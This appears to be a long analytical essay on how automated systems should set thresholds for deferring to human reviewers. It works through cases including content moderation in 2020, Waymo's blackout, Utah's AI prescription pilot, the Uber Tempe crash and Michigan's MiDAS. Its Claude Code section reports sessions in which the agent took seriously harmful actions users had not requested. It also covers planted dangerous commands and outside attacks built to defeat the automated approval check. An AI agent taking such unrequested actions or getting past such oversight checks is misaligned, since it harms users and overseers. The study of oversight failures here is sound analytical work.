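In a simulation of breast screening, CoDoC saved specialists' time. British programmes have two people read each mammogram, with a third opinion if necessary. CoDoC deferred some cases to this process and let the software decide the rest. Human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman, and the number of women called back for further tests fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000. The number of cancers detected stayed the same.

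In all these tests, clinicians had already read every image, so the probability that a clinician would take over a deferred case was 1. CoDoC's formula has no term for a film that waits months to be read. A screening service could send everyone whose deferred film is unread for a laboratory test. Each unread film would then cost the price of a test, as long as the laboratory had capacity.

### Translation when no translator is available

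Hospitals have a similar problem when patients do not share a language with the staff. In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule on machine translation, under the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination, for health providers and insurers that receive federal money. The rule requires them to have a qualified human translator review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex or technical language.

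The rule requires a reviewer however confident the system is. Under the rule, if none of a hospital's translators knows a patient's language, the hospital cannot give that patient an unreviewed machine translation of the discharge instructions, even a good one. For written text, the abstention threshold is effectively 1 until a translator is available.

Withholding a translation can harm the patient if they go home with instructions in English. With the losses from the earlier worked example and a U of 40, a system with neither reviewer nor fallback should release a translation when it is more than 60% likely to be right. But the patient may have a fallback, because the rule also requires language assistance such as qualified interpreters, who can go through the instructions by telephone. If an interpreter is available 70% of the time, the expected loss from withholding the translation falls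 from 40 to 17.6 and the threshold rises to 82%.

Rare languages are difficult because translation software tends to be less reliable where human translators are scarce. Languages with few professional translators often have little translated text from which a system can learn. Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, found that the software kept the overall meaning of 94% of statements in the best of seven languages and only 55% in the worst. Today's systems are much better, but a hospital that measures a system's accuracy in Spanish still knows little about that system's accuracy in a language few of its patients speak.

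A uniform rule therefore affects languages differently. It usually adds a review that the hospital can arrange for Spanish, but it may block translation into a rare language, where errors are also most likely. A hospital could reduce the harm by having qualified translators approve its most common instructions in advance, so that an urgent discharge needs only a few new sentences translated.

### Does requiring oversight deny people care?

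Many rules for medical AI assume that a competent person is available. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics opposes ceding life-and-death decisions to machines. Critics reply that such requirements make little sense where a system is used because no specialist is available. Ubenwa, for example, is an app used in rural Nigeria to detect signs of birth asphyxia, a lack of oxygen around the time of birth. Requiring an expert to confirm each result could leave a newborn with no assessment.

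The opposing argument is that a patient should not get a less safe service because they are poor. If a system needs a doctor's check in Paris, its mistakes are at least as harmful in Adamawa, and they may well do more harm there because nobody is there to notice them and the patient has less chance of a second opinion. Accepting unreviewed software could also make it easier for a government to avoid training specialists.

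Neither side usually states its assumptions as numbers, but their arguments imply quite different ones. The table gives illustrative values, with the loss from an uncaught error still set at 100. Using a fallback has a loss of 5, and the fallback is wrong in 3% of cases.

| | "Oversight denies care" | "Lower standards are unjust" |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of no answer (U) | 60, because untreated illness does great harm | 20, because the patient can often seek help later |
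| Takeover probability (a) | 0, because there are no specialists | 0.5, because some patients can reach one |
| Catch rate (q) | 0, with or without a rule | 0 now, but 0.9 if a rule makes services hire reviewers |
| Best threshold without a reviewer | 0.40 | 0.86 |

Much of the disagreement is about whether a rule would change the share of errors that reviewers catch. If the system is right 90% of the time, its answers have an expected loss of 10 without review and 1.9 with a reviewer who catches 90% of the errors. If the rule does not result in a reviewer and the service has to switch the system off, the loss is 60 under the first set of assumptions and 14 under the second.

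Under the first set, the rule does more good than harm only if it brings a reviewer to at least 86% of the places that would use the system. Under the second, the minimum is 33%. Both figures ignore the reviewer's pay. If the reviewers catch only a fifth of the errors, as the inexperienced radiologists did in the mammography experiment, the figures rise to 97% and 69%, and if the rule produces only a signature on each report, it has no benefit.

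The system's accuracy for the people concerned also matters. If it is right only 70% of the time for some group, the expected loss from an unreviewed answer is 30. That is still better than abstaining under the first set of assumptions, but worse under the second. Good average accuracy is therefore not enough to justify removing oversight, especially as most products in the South African study performed worse for older people.

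Some critics of compulsory review propose that governments test and certify systems before use, and provide legal remedies for people the systems harm. This moves oversight from the doctor to the state. Certification could keep out bad products, but it cannot catch an error in an individual patient's result. A single national certification would also have missed how heavily CAD4TB's accuracy at a given cut-off depended on the population. Certification would have to include local checks like those in Tondo, repeated whenever the software or the people being screened changed.

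The case for allowing tuberculosis screening software to work without a radiologist seems strong, because the software is about as accurate as the available readers and a laboratory confirms the positive results. The case is weaker for a system whose answer leads directly to treatment, or for one that has never been compared with the local staff it would replace.

The dispute also leaves out remote help, which is often available and raises the takeover probability without putting a specialist in every clinic. In Thailand, specialists could look at photographs from a distance, and in American hospitals an interpreter may be available by telephone. Remote help is much less useful for a newborn who needs oxygen within minutes, and in that case the critics' high value of U is hard to dispute.

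In *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, Carnimeo reports interviews and group discussions in Tondo. Participants found the screening convenient but disagreed about whether such "high-tech" tools were reliable, and they stressed that the tools should meet local healthcare needs. A programme could ask the people it screens whether they would prefer an immediate answer that nobody has checked or a later one from a doctor. Their replies would be better evidence about U than an outsider's guess.

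## What operators did when human review was withdrawn

Adamawa and Tondo had always been short of specialists. Other operators had enough human reviewers and built their systems around them, then lost them suddenly or gave them up on purpose. Their records often show which way they moved the threshold, but are weaker evidence of whether the move was right, because whatever removes the reviewers tends to change the cases too. For example, the pandemic that sent moderators home probably also changed what people posted, and the blackout that overwhelmed a help desk also caused traffic jams.

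### YouTube in the spring of 2020

YouTube's software normally flags videos that may break the rules, and people decide whether to remove them. YouTube calls these people reviewers, but they are fallbacks, because the software removes nothing before they decide. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*, they clear millions of flagged videos every quarter.

When the pandemic reduced the number of human reviewers, YouTube chose to let its software remove more videos unchecked, including some that broke no rule. It had also considered limiting enforcement to what the remaining staff could check, which would have kept removals accurate but left more harmful videos up.

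YouTube removed 11.4 million videos from April to June, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), and said this was more than double the previous quarter's total. Removals for violent extremism, where YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy, rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

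Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* reports that reinstatements went from 41,000 to 161,000. The share of appeals that succeeded therefore rose from 25% to 50%.

The 50% can't be taken as the software's error rate, because creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals and those with a good case were probably more likely to appeal. Reinstated videos made up 1.4% of all removals, which is roughly the minimum share that were wrong. The share of mistakes that appeals reversed is just as uncertain. It would be about 28% if 5% of removals were wrong, but only about 7% if 20% were.

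The main change was in a, the chance that a person would take over a flagged video. YouTube also judged that U, the loss from leaving such a video alone, was high. The theory then recommends a lower threshold for removal. Suppose leaving a harmful video up is a loss of 30, removing a harmless one is a loss of 10, and a human check is a loss of 2 and is always right. When reviewers are available, the software should remove a video by itself only if it is more than 80% sure the video is harmful, because below that the expected loss from a wrong removal is greater than the loss from a check. Without reviewers, it should remove any video that is more than 25% likely to be harmful.

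On YouTube, a removal normally brings a strike against the channel, and repeated strikes can close it. YouTube withheld strikes for videos that no person had checked, unless it had very high confidence that a video broke the rules. This made a wrong removal less harmful, which supports a lower threshold for removing videos.

The high threshold for strikes also makes sense, because withholding a deserved strike does little harm once the video is gone. If that harm is rated 2 and the harm of a wrong strike is rated 40, the software should issue a strike without a human only when it is more than 95% sure. The same staff shortage justified a low threshold for removals and a high one for penalties. YouTube closed about 2 million channels in each quarter, which fits this policy, although strikes are not the only reason it closes channels.

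YouTube's account does not include the number of harmful videos that stayed up, so it cannot show whether viewers were safer than they would have been under the other option. Comparing appeals between quarters is also risky because, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, the company changed its method in June 2020 to count only appeals against video removals.

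### Facebook's removals rose and fell

Facebook also sent its moderators home in March 2020. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, wrote that the company relied heavily on people to review posts about suicide and self-injury and posts that exploit children, and to help improve the software that finds near-identical copies. If moderators were as important as this suggests, removals should have fallen first in these categories.

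The table combines Rosen's figures with those reported by Gizmodo. They count posts on which the company took action, which usually means removal.

| Category | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Instagram | about 1 million | 479,000 |
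| Child nudity and exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 808,900 | 3.3 million |
| Terrorism, Facebook | 6.3 million | 8.7 million |

Of the four figures for categories that depended on human review, three fell. The fourth, for child exploitation on Facebook, rose, perhaps because more of the material there was copies that the software already recognised.

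The fall in suicide and self-injury removals on Facebook is hard to interpret. The figure had been 5 million at the end of 2019, so most of the decline came before the first full quarter without moderators. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* also lists later changes to the company's 2020 figures for this category.

Fewer removals could also mean that there were fewer harmful posts. Facebook tries to measure this separately by estimating how often users see such posts. For suicide and self-injury, Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) gives only an upper limit of 0.05% of views, so a doubling could easily go undetected. For hate speech, Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020) gave the first global estimate a quarter later, 0.10% to 0.11% of views, so there was no earlier figure to compare it with.

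For suicide and self-injury, a fell and U was probably high, so the theory seems to imply that Facebook should have done what YouTube did with extremist videos. Facebook apparently left more posts alone instead. This may still have been reasonable, because a post about recovering from self-harm can look much like one that encourages it, and mistakenly removing a recovery post could cut someone off from help.

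For hate speech, q also fell, because Facebook could not always offer appeals. This was a reason to remove less, but removals more than doubled. Rosen attributes the increase to better software and its extension to more languages, either of which could increase removals without any change in the threshold. Facebook's figures therefore support the claim that some categories depended on human reviewers, but they can't be used to test the theory.

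### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car that is unsure may wait and ask a remote assistant to confirm that it can go. The assistant is the fallback. Nobody can correct a bad crossing before it does harm, so there is no reviewer, and q was zero before, during and after the blackout.

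Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), Waymo (2026) said that signals began to fail around noon, but its cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal. Answers slowed, and some cars waited at intersections for them. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

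*Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that the company has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. If all of them had been out at once and every assistant had worked on San Francisco, each assistant would have had about 12 cars. That is manageable when cars need help at different times, but in a blackout many need it at once. The average response time on ordinary days is therefore a poor guide to response times during a blackout.

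Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and some had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The agency acknowledges that the cars' effects are hard to separate from the blackout's, and it thinks busy staff left many incidents unrecorded.

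### What "more decisively" means

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small. After the blackout, it began giving the cars information about power outages so they could cross dark intersections "more decisively" and with fewer requests.

The theory supports a lower threshold here. During the blackout, *a* fell, and *U* rose because a stationary car could block an ambulance or a whole street. As in the queue model, a longer backlog makes deferral less valuable. Suppose a bad crossing carries a loss of 100 and a prompt confirmation a loss of 0.2. A car that estimates a 98% chance of crossing safely faces an expected loss of 2 if it crosses, so it should request confirmation. If only 30% of requests are answered in time and each of the others carries a loss of 5, the expected loss from requesting confirmation is about 3.6, so the car should cross.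 The threshold drops from 0.998 to 0.964.

But Waymo may have given its cars more information rather than lowered the threshold. A car that knows the whole district has lost power has better grounds for believing that a signal is dark. If this raises its chance of being right from 98% to 99.9%, it can cross with the old threshold still in place, and with less risk than before. Waymo's description fits this explanation at least as well. Where more information is available, it is the better remedy, because it reduces requests for human review without accepting more bad crossings.

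Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars had trouble. The timing seems to have mattered. Most of the incidents reported to the city happened between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, because cars that were already stuck stayed in the way. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about failed signals.

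In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that a car that waits for assistance by pausing in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, should arguably have a lower official level of automation. Smith also suspects that companies handle requests for assistance badly when the requests exceed their capacity. Some stalled cars were blocking others, so assistants may have to free them in a particular order.

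Smith's objection is about U, which a company can reduce without changing the threshold. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the US Senate that its trucks perform a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, when a remote assistant doesn't answer. If a waiting vehicle does almost no harm, the company can keep a high threshold through a long backlog. But pulling over is harder on a crowded city street, so Waymo probably needs to adjust the threshold as well as reduce U.

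Remote assistants also make mistakes, and the more often they do, the less useful it is for a car to request their help. School Bus Fleet reported that a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it a wrong answer.

### What regulators did next

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulates the safety of driverless cars, adopted new rules in April 2026. They require companies to answer emergency services within 30 seconds and, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, to direct their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official order. They also set standards for remote staff. The rules address a and U, but let each company decide how sure a car must be before it moves.

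The CPUC, which licenses the passenger service, asked Waymo for its procedures for major disruptions and approved an expansion in August. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout, but the CPUC ruled in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) that road safety was a matter for the DMV. Baker's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision from September, covers exemptions, permits and other administrative questions. Neither document establishes why the cars stalled or whether Waymo had enough assistants.

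Waymo cars later contributed to gridlock on July 4, after which the mayor asked the state for tougher standards, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). In November, several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). These events don't show that the changes made after the blackout failed, because a flooded street is a different problem from a dark signal, and the city has not had another blackout of the same kind to test them.

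*SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that, days after the flooding, Waymo agreed to pause service before the next storm. A pause is also an abstention. It keeps cars from blocking anyone, but it leaves riders without service. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that a city can't simply tell a janitor going home at night, or an emergency-room technician going to work, that driving is too hard today. The U of a pause will rise as more people depend on the cars.

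### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which the company Doctronic uses an AI system to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension and diabetes. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the pilot is meant to help patients who struggle to get renewals because of cost or a shortage of clinicians. Doctronic may renew only drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed.

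Utah planned the withdrawal of human review in advance for its AI prescription renewal pilot. Physicians check the renewals of the first 250 patients before they take effect and those of the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. According to Fortune (2026), the initial batch is 250 renewals for each category of medication, which could be many more in total, and the later rate of review is 10%.

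In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. TechTarget reports that the system escalated the other 28% to a physician. So for every 100 requests, physicians objected to six or seven renewals that the system would have made.

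Some of those objections may have been differences of opinion, and some of the agreement may have come from automation bias. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. Utah's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended. The state replied that physicians were still checking every recommendation, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. The published results therefore describe the system with its reviewers in place and don't yet show what happens without them.

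The plan reduces q in stages while keeping physicians available for escalated cases, so a should stay about the same. The theory then recommends a rising threshold. With the losses from the worked example, and physicians who catch 90% of the errors in whatever they read, the thresholds would be roughly as follows:

| Stage | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Physicians check every renewal before it takes effect | 0.58 |
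| Physicians check every renewal afterwards | 0.83 |
| Physicians check 10% of renewals | 0.91 |

For the middle figure, an error caught late counts as 40 instead of 10, because the patient may already have taken the drug. The last figure is based on the generous assumption that physicians catch the errors in their sample early enough for each to count as only 10.

If every objection in the first stage was correct, 91% of recommendations were right, which is about the same as the last threshold. Many individual recommendations would then fall below that threshold, so the system should escalate considerably more than 28% of requests once review becomes occasional. According to Healthesystems, pharmacists can also send a renewal to a physician, so the threshold could be somewhat lower if they catch many errors. The pilot's managers can estimate how many they catch while physicians still read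 everything, by comparing the renewals that pharmacists question with those that physicians reject.

If Utah's escalation rate stays at 28% while the checks fall to 10%, either the system has become more accurate or the state has accepted more uncaught errors. The rate alone won't show which, so someone needs to judge separately and carefully how many of the sampled renewals were wrong.

### Approval prompts in Claude Code

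Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users for permission before running many of its commands, which made them the reviewers of its proposed actions. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most of these prompts with an automated check by default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Users can still choose to approve actions themselves.

Users had been approving 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An agreement rate does not show whether people were still reading the prompts, but Anthropic also ran an experiment that gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

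The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Both the low-prevalence effect and fatigue would predict this decline. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users do. But the planted commands were obviously dangerous, which should have made them easier to catch than most real mistakes.

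Keeping the human as a second reviewer would have helped very little in this experiment. The automated check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those, so the two together would have caught 89.6% instead of 89.0%.

Anthropic also had an AI model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions where users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated check.

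These percentages are less conclusive than the experiment. The users had chosen which arrangement to use, and those who kept the prompts may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged sessions with the automated check more than about 2.6 times as often as the others, the automated check could have had more harmful sessions overall. Anthropic does not give the flagging rates. It also sells the product, although outside companies carried out some of its other tests. In one, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, used artificial attacks designed to defeat the check. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

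For many users, human review had ended before August. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either used that setting or told the program to stop asking about certain commands. For those users, an automated reviewer should be compared with no reviewer.

If the experimental rates hold in ordinary use, replacing the human reviewer with something better raised q from 0.14 to 0.89. With the usual losses, this lowers the threshold for acting from 0.91 to 0.60. The threshold would be 0.92 without any reviewer, so the testers' approval lowered it by about one percentage point. Anthropic did let more actions go ahead without asking a person, which is consistent with the theory. Its figures don't show whether Claude also became more willing to propose doubtful actions, so we can't tell from them whether Claude's own threshold moved.

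The change also affects a and U. If an agent running overnight asks a question while its user is asleep, a and the chance of human review are both close to zero until morning. Waiting often delays the work by only a few hours, which is a weak reason to let the agent risk a company's data. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Its own figures suggest that people can be more useful when an agent asks them about larger decisions. Users rejected only 3% of requests to approve single actions, but 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Many users probably rejected plans because they wanted something different, not because the plans were dangerous, but at that rate they were evidently reading them.

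## Investigations of failures where the assumed review did not happen

Anthropic planted some dangerous commands and found that its testers refused few of them. Most operators never run such a test, and some learn what their reviewers were catching only when someone investigates after harm has occurred. Investigators often find that the review existed on paper but caught few errors or none.

Investigators can demand video, emails and testimony, so their reports contain details that companies rarely publish. But they don't investigate test drives on which the operator looked up in time. These cases can therefore help explain how review fails, but they can't show the share of systems in which it fails.

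### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the car made a mistake. The timeline below comes from the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

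| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travelling at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | "Bicycle", not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her | Looking down |
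| 1.2 | "Bicycle", directly in the car's path; the software detects an emergency and holds back from braking | Looking down |
| 1 | Still not braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it never detected that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road. It also didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

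The delay from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact was deliberate. When a situation required very hard or very sudden braking, which Uber defined as an emergency, the car suppressed braking for one second while the software checked for a false alarm or the operator took control. The car did not signal to the operator that this second had begun. Afterwards, it braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision within Uber's braking limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have softened the impact.

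The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* (2018), which Fortune (2018) and others covered at the time, differed somewhat from the final report. According to the preliminary report, the car detected the emergency 1.3 seconds before impact, emergency braking was switched off whenever the computer was driving, and the system was not designed to alert the operator. The operator told investigators that neither phone in the car had been in use, but the final report established that the operator's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip.

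Uber never put a number on the share of the car's mistakes that an operator would catch, but the one-second delay made sense only if that share was high. Suppose hitting a pedestrian is 200 times as bad as a needless hard stop, and 97 of every 100 emergencies the software detects are false alarms. If the operator would prevent 90% of the real collisions, the expected loss from driving on is 0.03 × 0.1 × 200 = 0.6, compared with 1 from stopping. If the operator isn't watching, the expected loss from driving on is 6. The car should therefore drive on only if it is more than 95% sure that the way is clear when the operator is attentive, and more than 99.5% sure when the operator isn't.

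Uber's concern about needless braking was reasonable. In the 18 months before the crash, its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of those followed a needless stop.

The operator's actual catch rate is unknown, because one missed pedestrian isn't enough to estimate it. But the camera inside the car recorded the operator looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. About 23 minutes before the crash, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road.

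The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. If the car had alerted the operator at the start of the emergency, the operator would have had 1.2 seconds, which is very little time to look up, understand the situation and brake. An operator could therefore work as a reviewer by watching the road throughout, but hardly as a fallback alerted at the last moment.

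Uber had good reason to doubt that its operators were watching the road. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB also notes that people are worse at catching rare failures. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, even though it rarely checked its videos of operators, and usually only after someone reported a problem. It employed 254 operators in Tempe alone. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's videos before the crash.

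About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped sending a second employee in each car to take notes on its behaviour. Uber thought a new tablet made this easy enough for the driver to do alone, and it wanted to run more cars. In the NTSB's view, the second employee had been a second observer and a reminder to the driver to pay attention. This is the opposite of the shirking that Sagan expected from additional guards, perhaps because the two employees sat side by side.

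Removing the one-second delay alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that a car braking within that limit, starting 1.2 seconds before the crash, would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the faster build-up Uber later allowed, the speed would have been about 23 mph.

A higher threshold for continuing at full speed could have done more, because the software had been changing its classification for four seconds before it detected an emergency. A car that slowed down whenever its classification of an object ahead kept changing would have had time to stop. It would also have slowed for many harmless objects, but that would have mattered little on a test drive with no passengers.

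The car already had another possible safeguard. Volvo had fitted its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled in self-driving mode because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. (The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.)

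When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed both the car and the review:

- The software no longer delayed emergency braking, and it braked hard even if it could only soften a collision.
- It kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, and allowed for people crossing anywhere.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on.
- Each car had two employees again, and a camera sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.
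- The top speed was 25 mph instead of 45.

Uber reported no increase in false emergency braking at the lower speed. In its own simulation of the crash, the newer software started braking more than four seconds before the point of impact, without the operator's help. On the night of the crash, the car lacked an attentive operator, Volvo's braking system and better software, any one of which might have prevented the crash.

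The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

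From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* describes the process, which could run from start to finish without a human:

1. MiDAS compared claims with employers' wage records and sent the claimant a questionnaire if they did not match.
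2. If the claimant did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, MiDAS recorded that they had deliberately misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant indicated that any mistake was unintentional.
3. MiDAS demanded repayment, plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
4. If the claimant did not protest within 30 days and did not pay, the agency took the money from tax refunds and wages.

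Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS could not assess intent and treated a failure to respond as proof. In 2014 the agency made more than 26,000 fraud findings, over five times the yearly average, according to Michigan Public (2015).

CSG, a consulting firm, had advised the agency to have MiDAS only propose decisions and have an examiner review them. Even this plan favored the computer's decision, because an examiner who disagreed with it would have needed a manager's consent. Stephen Geskey, a senior official, testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud but that his advice "went unheeded" (quoted in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*).

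The agency later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The results are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| | Decided by computer alone | Referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Findings re-examined | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |

Many accounts, including Ford School (2024), give an error rate of 93% for the automated findings. According to Associated Press (2017), that figure comes from an earlier stage of the review, which covered 22,427 cases. In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud, so MiDAS was wrong about fraud more often than about the overpayment.

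The agency re-examined only fraud findings, so the drop from 85% to 44% does not show how much human review helped. If an investigator cleared someone, the case does not appear in the table. The missing cases are the errors that investigators caught, and without them the share of errors they caught could be almost anything.

Suppose the two groups of cases were alike, so that 85 of every 100 accusations that reached an investigator were wrong, and that investigators never cleared a real fraudster. For 44% of the remaining findings to be wrong, investigators must have caught about 73 of the 85 wrong accusations and missed 12, a catch rate of 86%. The catch rate falls to 48% if only 60 of the 100 accusations were wrong to begin with, and to zero if 44 were.

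The two groups probably weren't alike. Cases in the second group included contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), and people who reply may differ from those who never saw the letter. Contact could also have helped by giving the agency information that was not in the file. That would be a benefit of involving staff, but a second person who only read the same file would not provide it.

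Staff could also apply the same rules as MiDAS, including the rule that no reply meant fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had so far reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings with some staff involvement. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had originally spread a claimant's wages evenly over a quarter, which made it look as if the person had worked in weeks when they had not. An examiner who followed the agency's policy would have approved this averaging however carefully they read the file. Reversals for all other reasons made up about 13% of the findings.

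A person accused of fraud could also seek review by asking the agency to reconsider, then going to an administrative law judge, asking that judge for a rehearing, and appealing to a commission and finally a court. Appeals resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from this period. Even if every one overturned a wrong finding, appeals corrected no more than about 10% of the errors, since the agency later found some 44,000 others.

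Many people probably did not know they had anything to appeal. One woman stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. Almost a year later the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she no longer had much reason to check, and in 2015 it charged her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. Those who did appeal joined a backlog of all the agency's appeals, which peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016).

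Nominal review can still protect the officials who run a system. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, a federal appeals court granted two of the agency's supervisors immunity from a lawsuit by four claimants. One reason was that the claimants had received notices and could have used several levels of appeal before the state took any money. The court considered whether earlier cases had clearly established a right to better procedures, not whether the notices were constitutional or how many errors the appeals corrected.

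Michigan's system, MiDAS, did not estimate the probability of fraud, so it had no threshold to raise. A high enough threshold would have prevented most of the harm. Only 15% of the findings that MiDAS made alone were upheld, so a system that required even a 50% chance of fraud should have made few of them. Abstaining would also have done little damage, because the agency had examiners and old overpayments were not urgent.

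In August 2015 the agency reserved all fraud decisions for trained staff, which in effect raised the threshold to 1. Michigan later banned fraud findings based only on computer-identified discrepancies. The agency also had to change the rules its staff applied, because the federal Department of Labor disallowed averaging wages. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, and in January 2024 a court approved a further settlement of $20 million.

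### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, also averaged income, but over a year instead of a quarter. The Department of Human Services took each person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits (LSJ, a magazine for lawyers).

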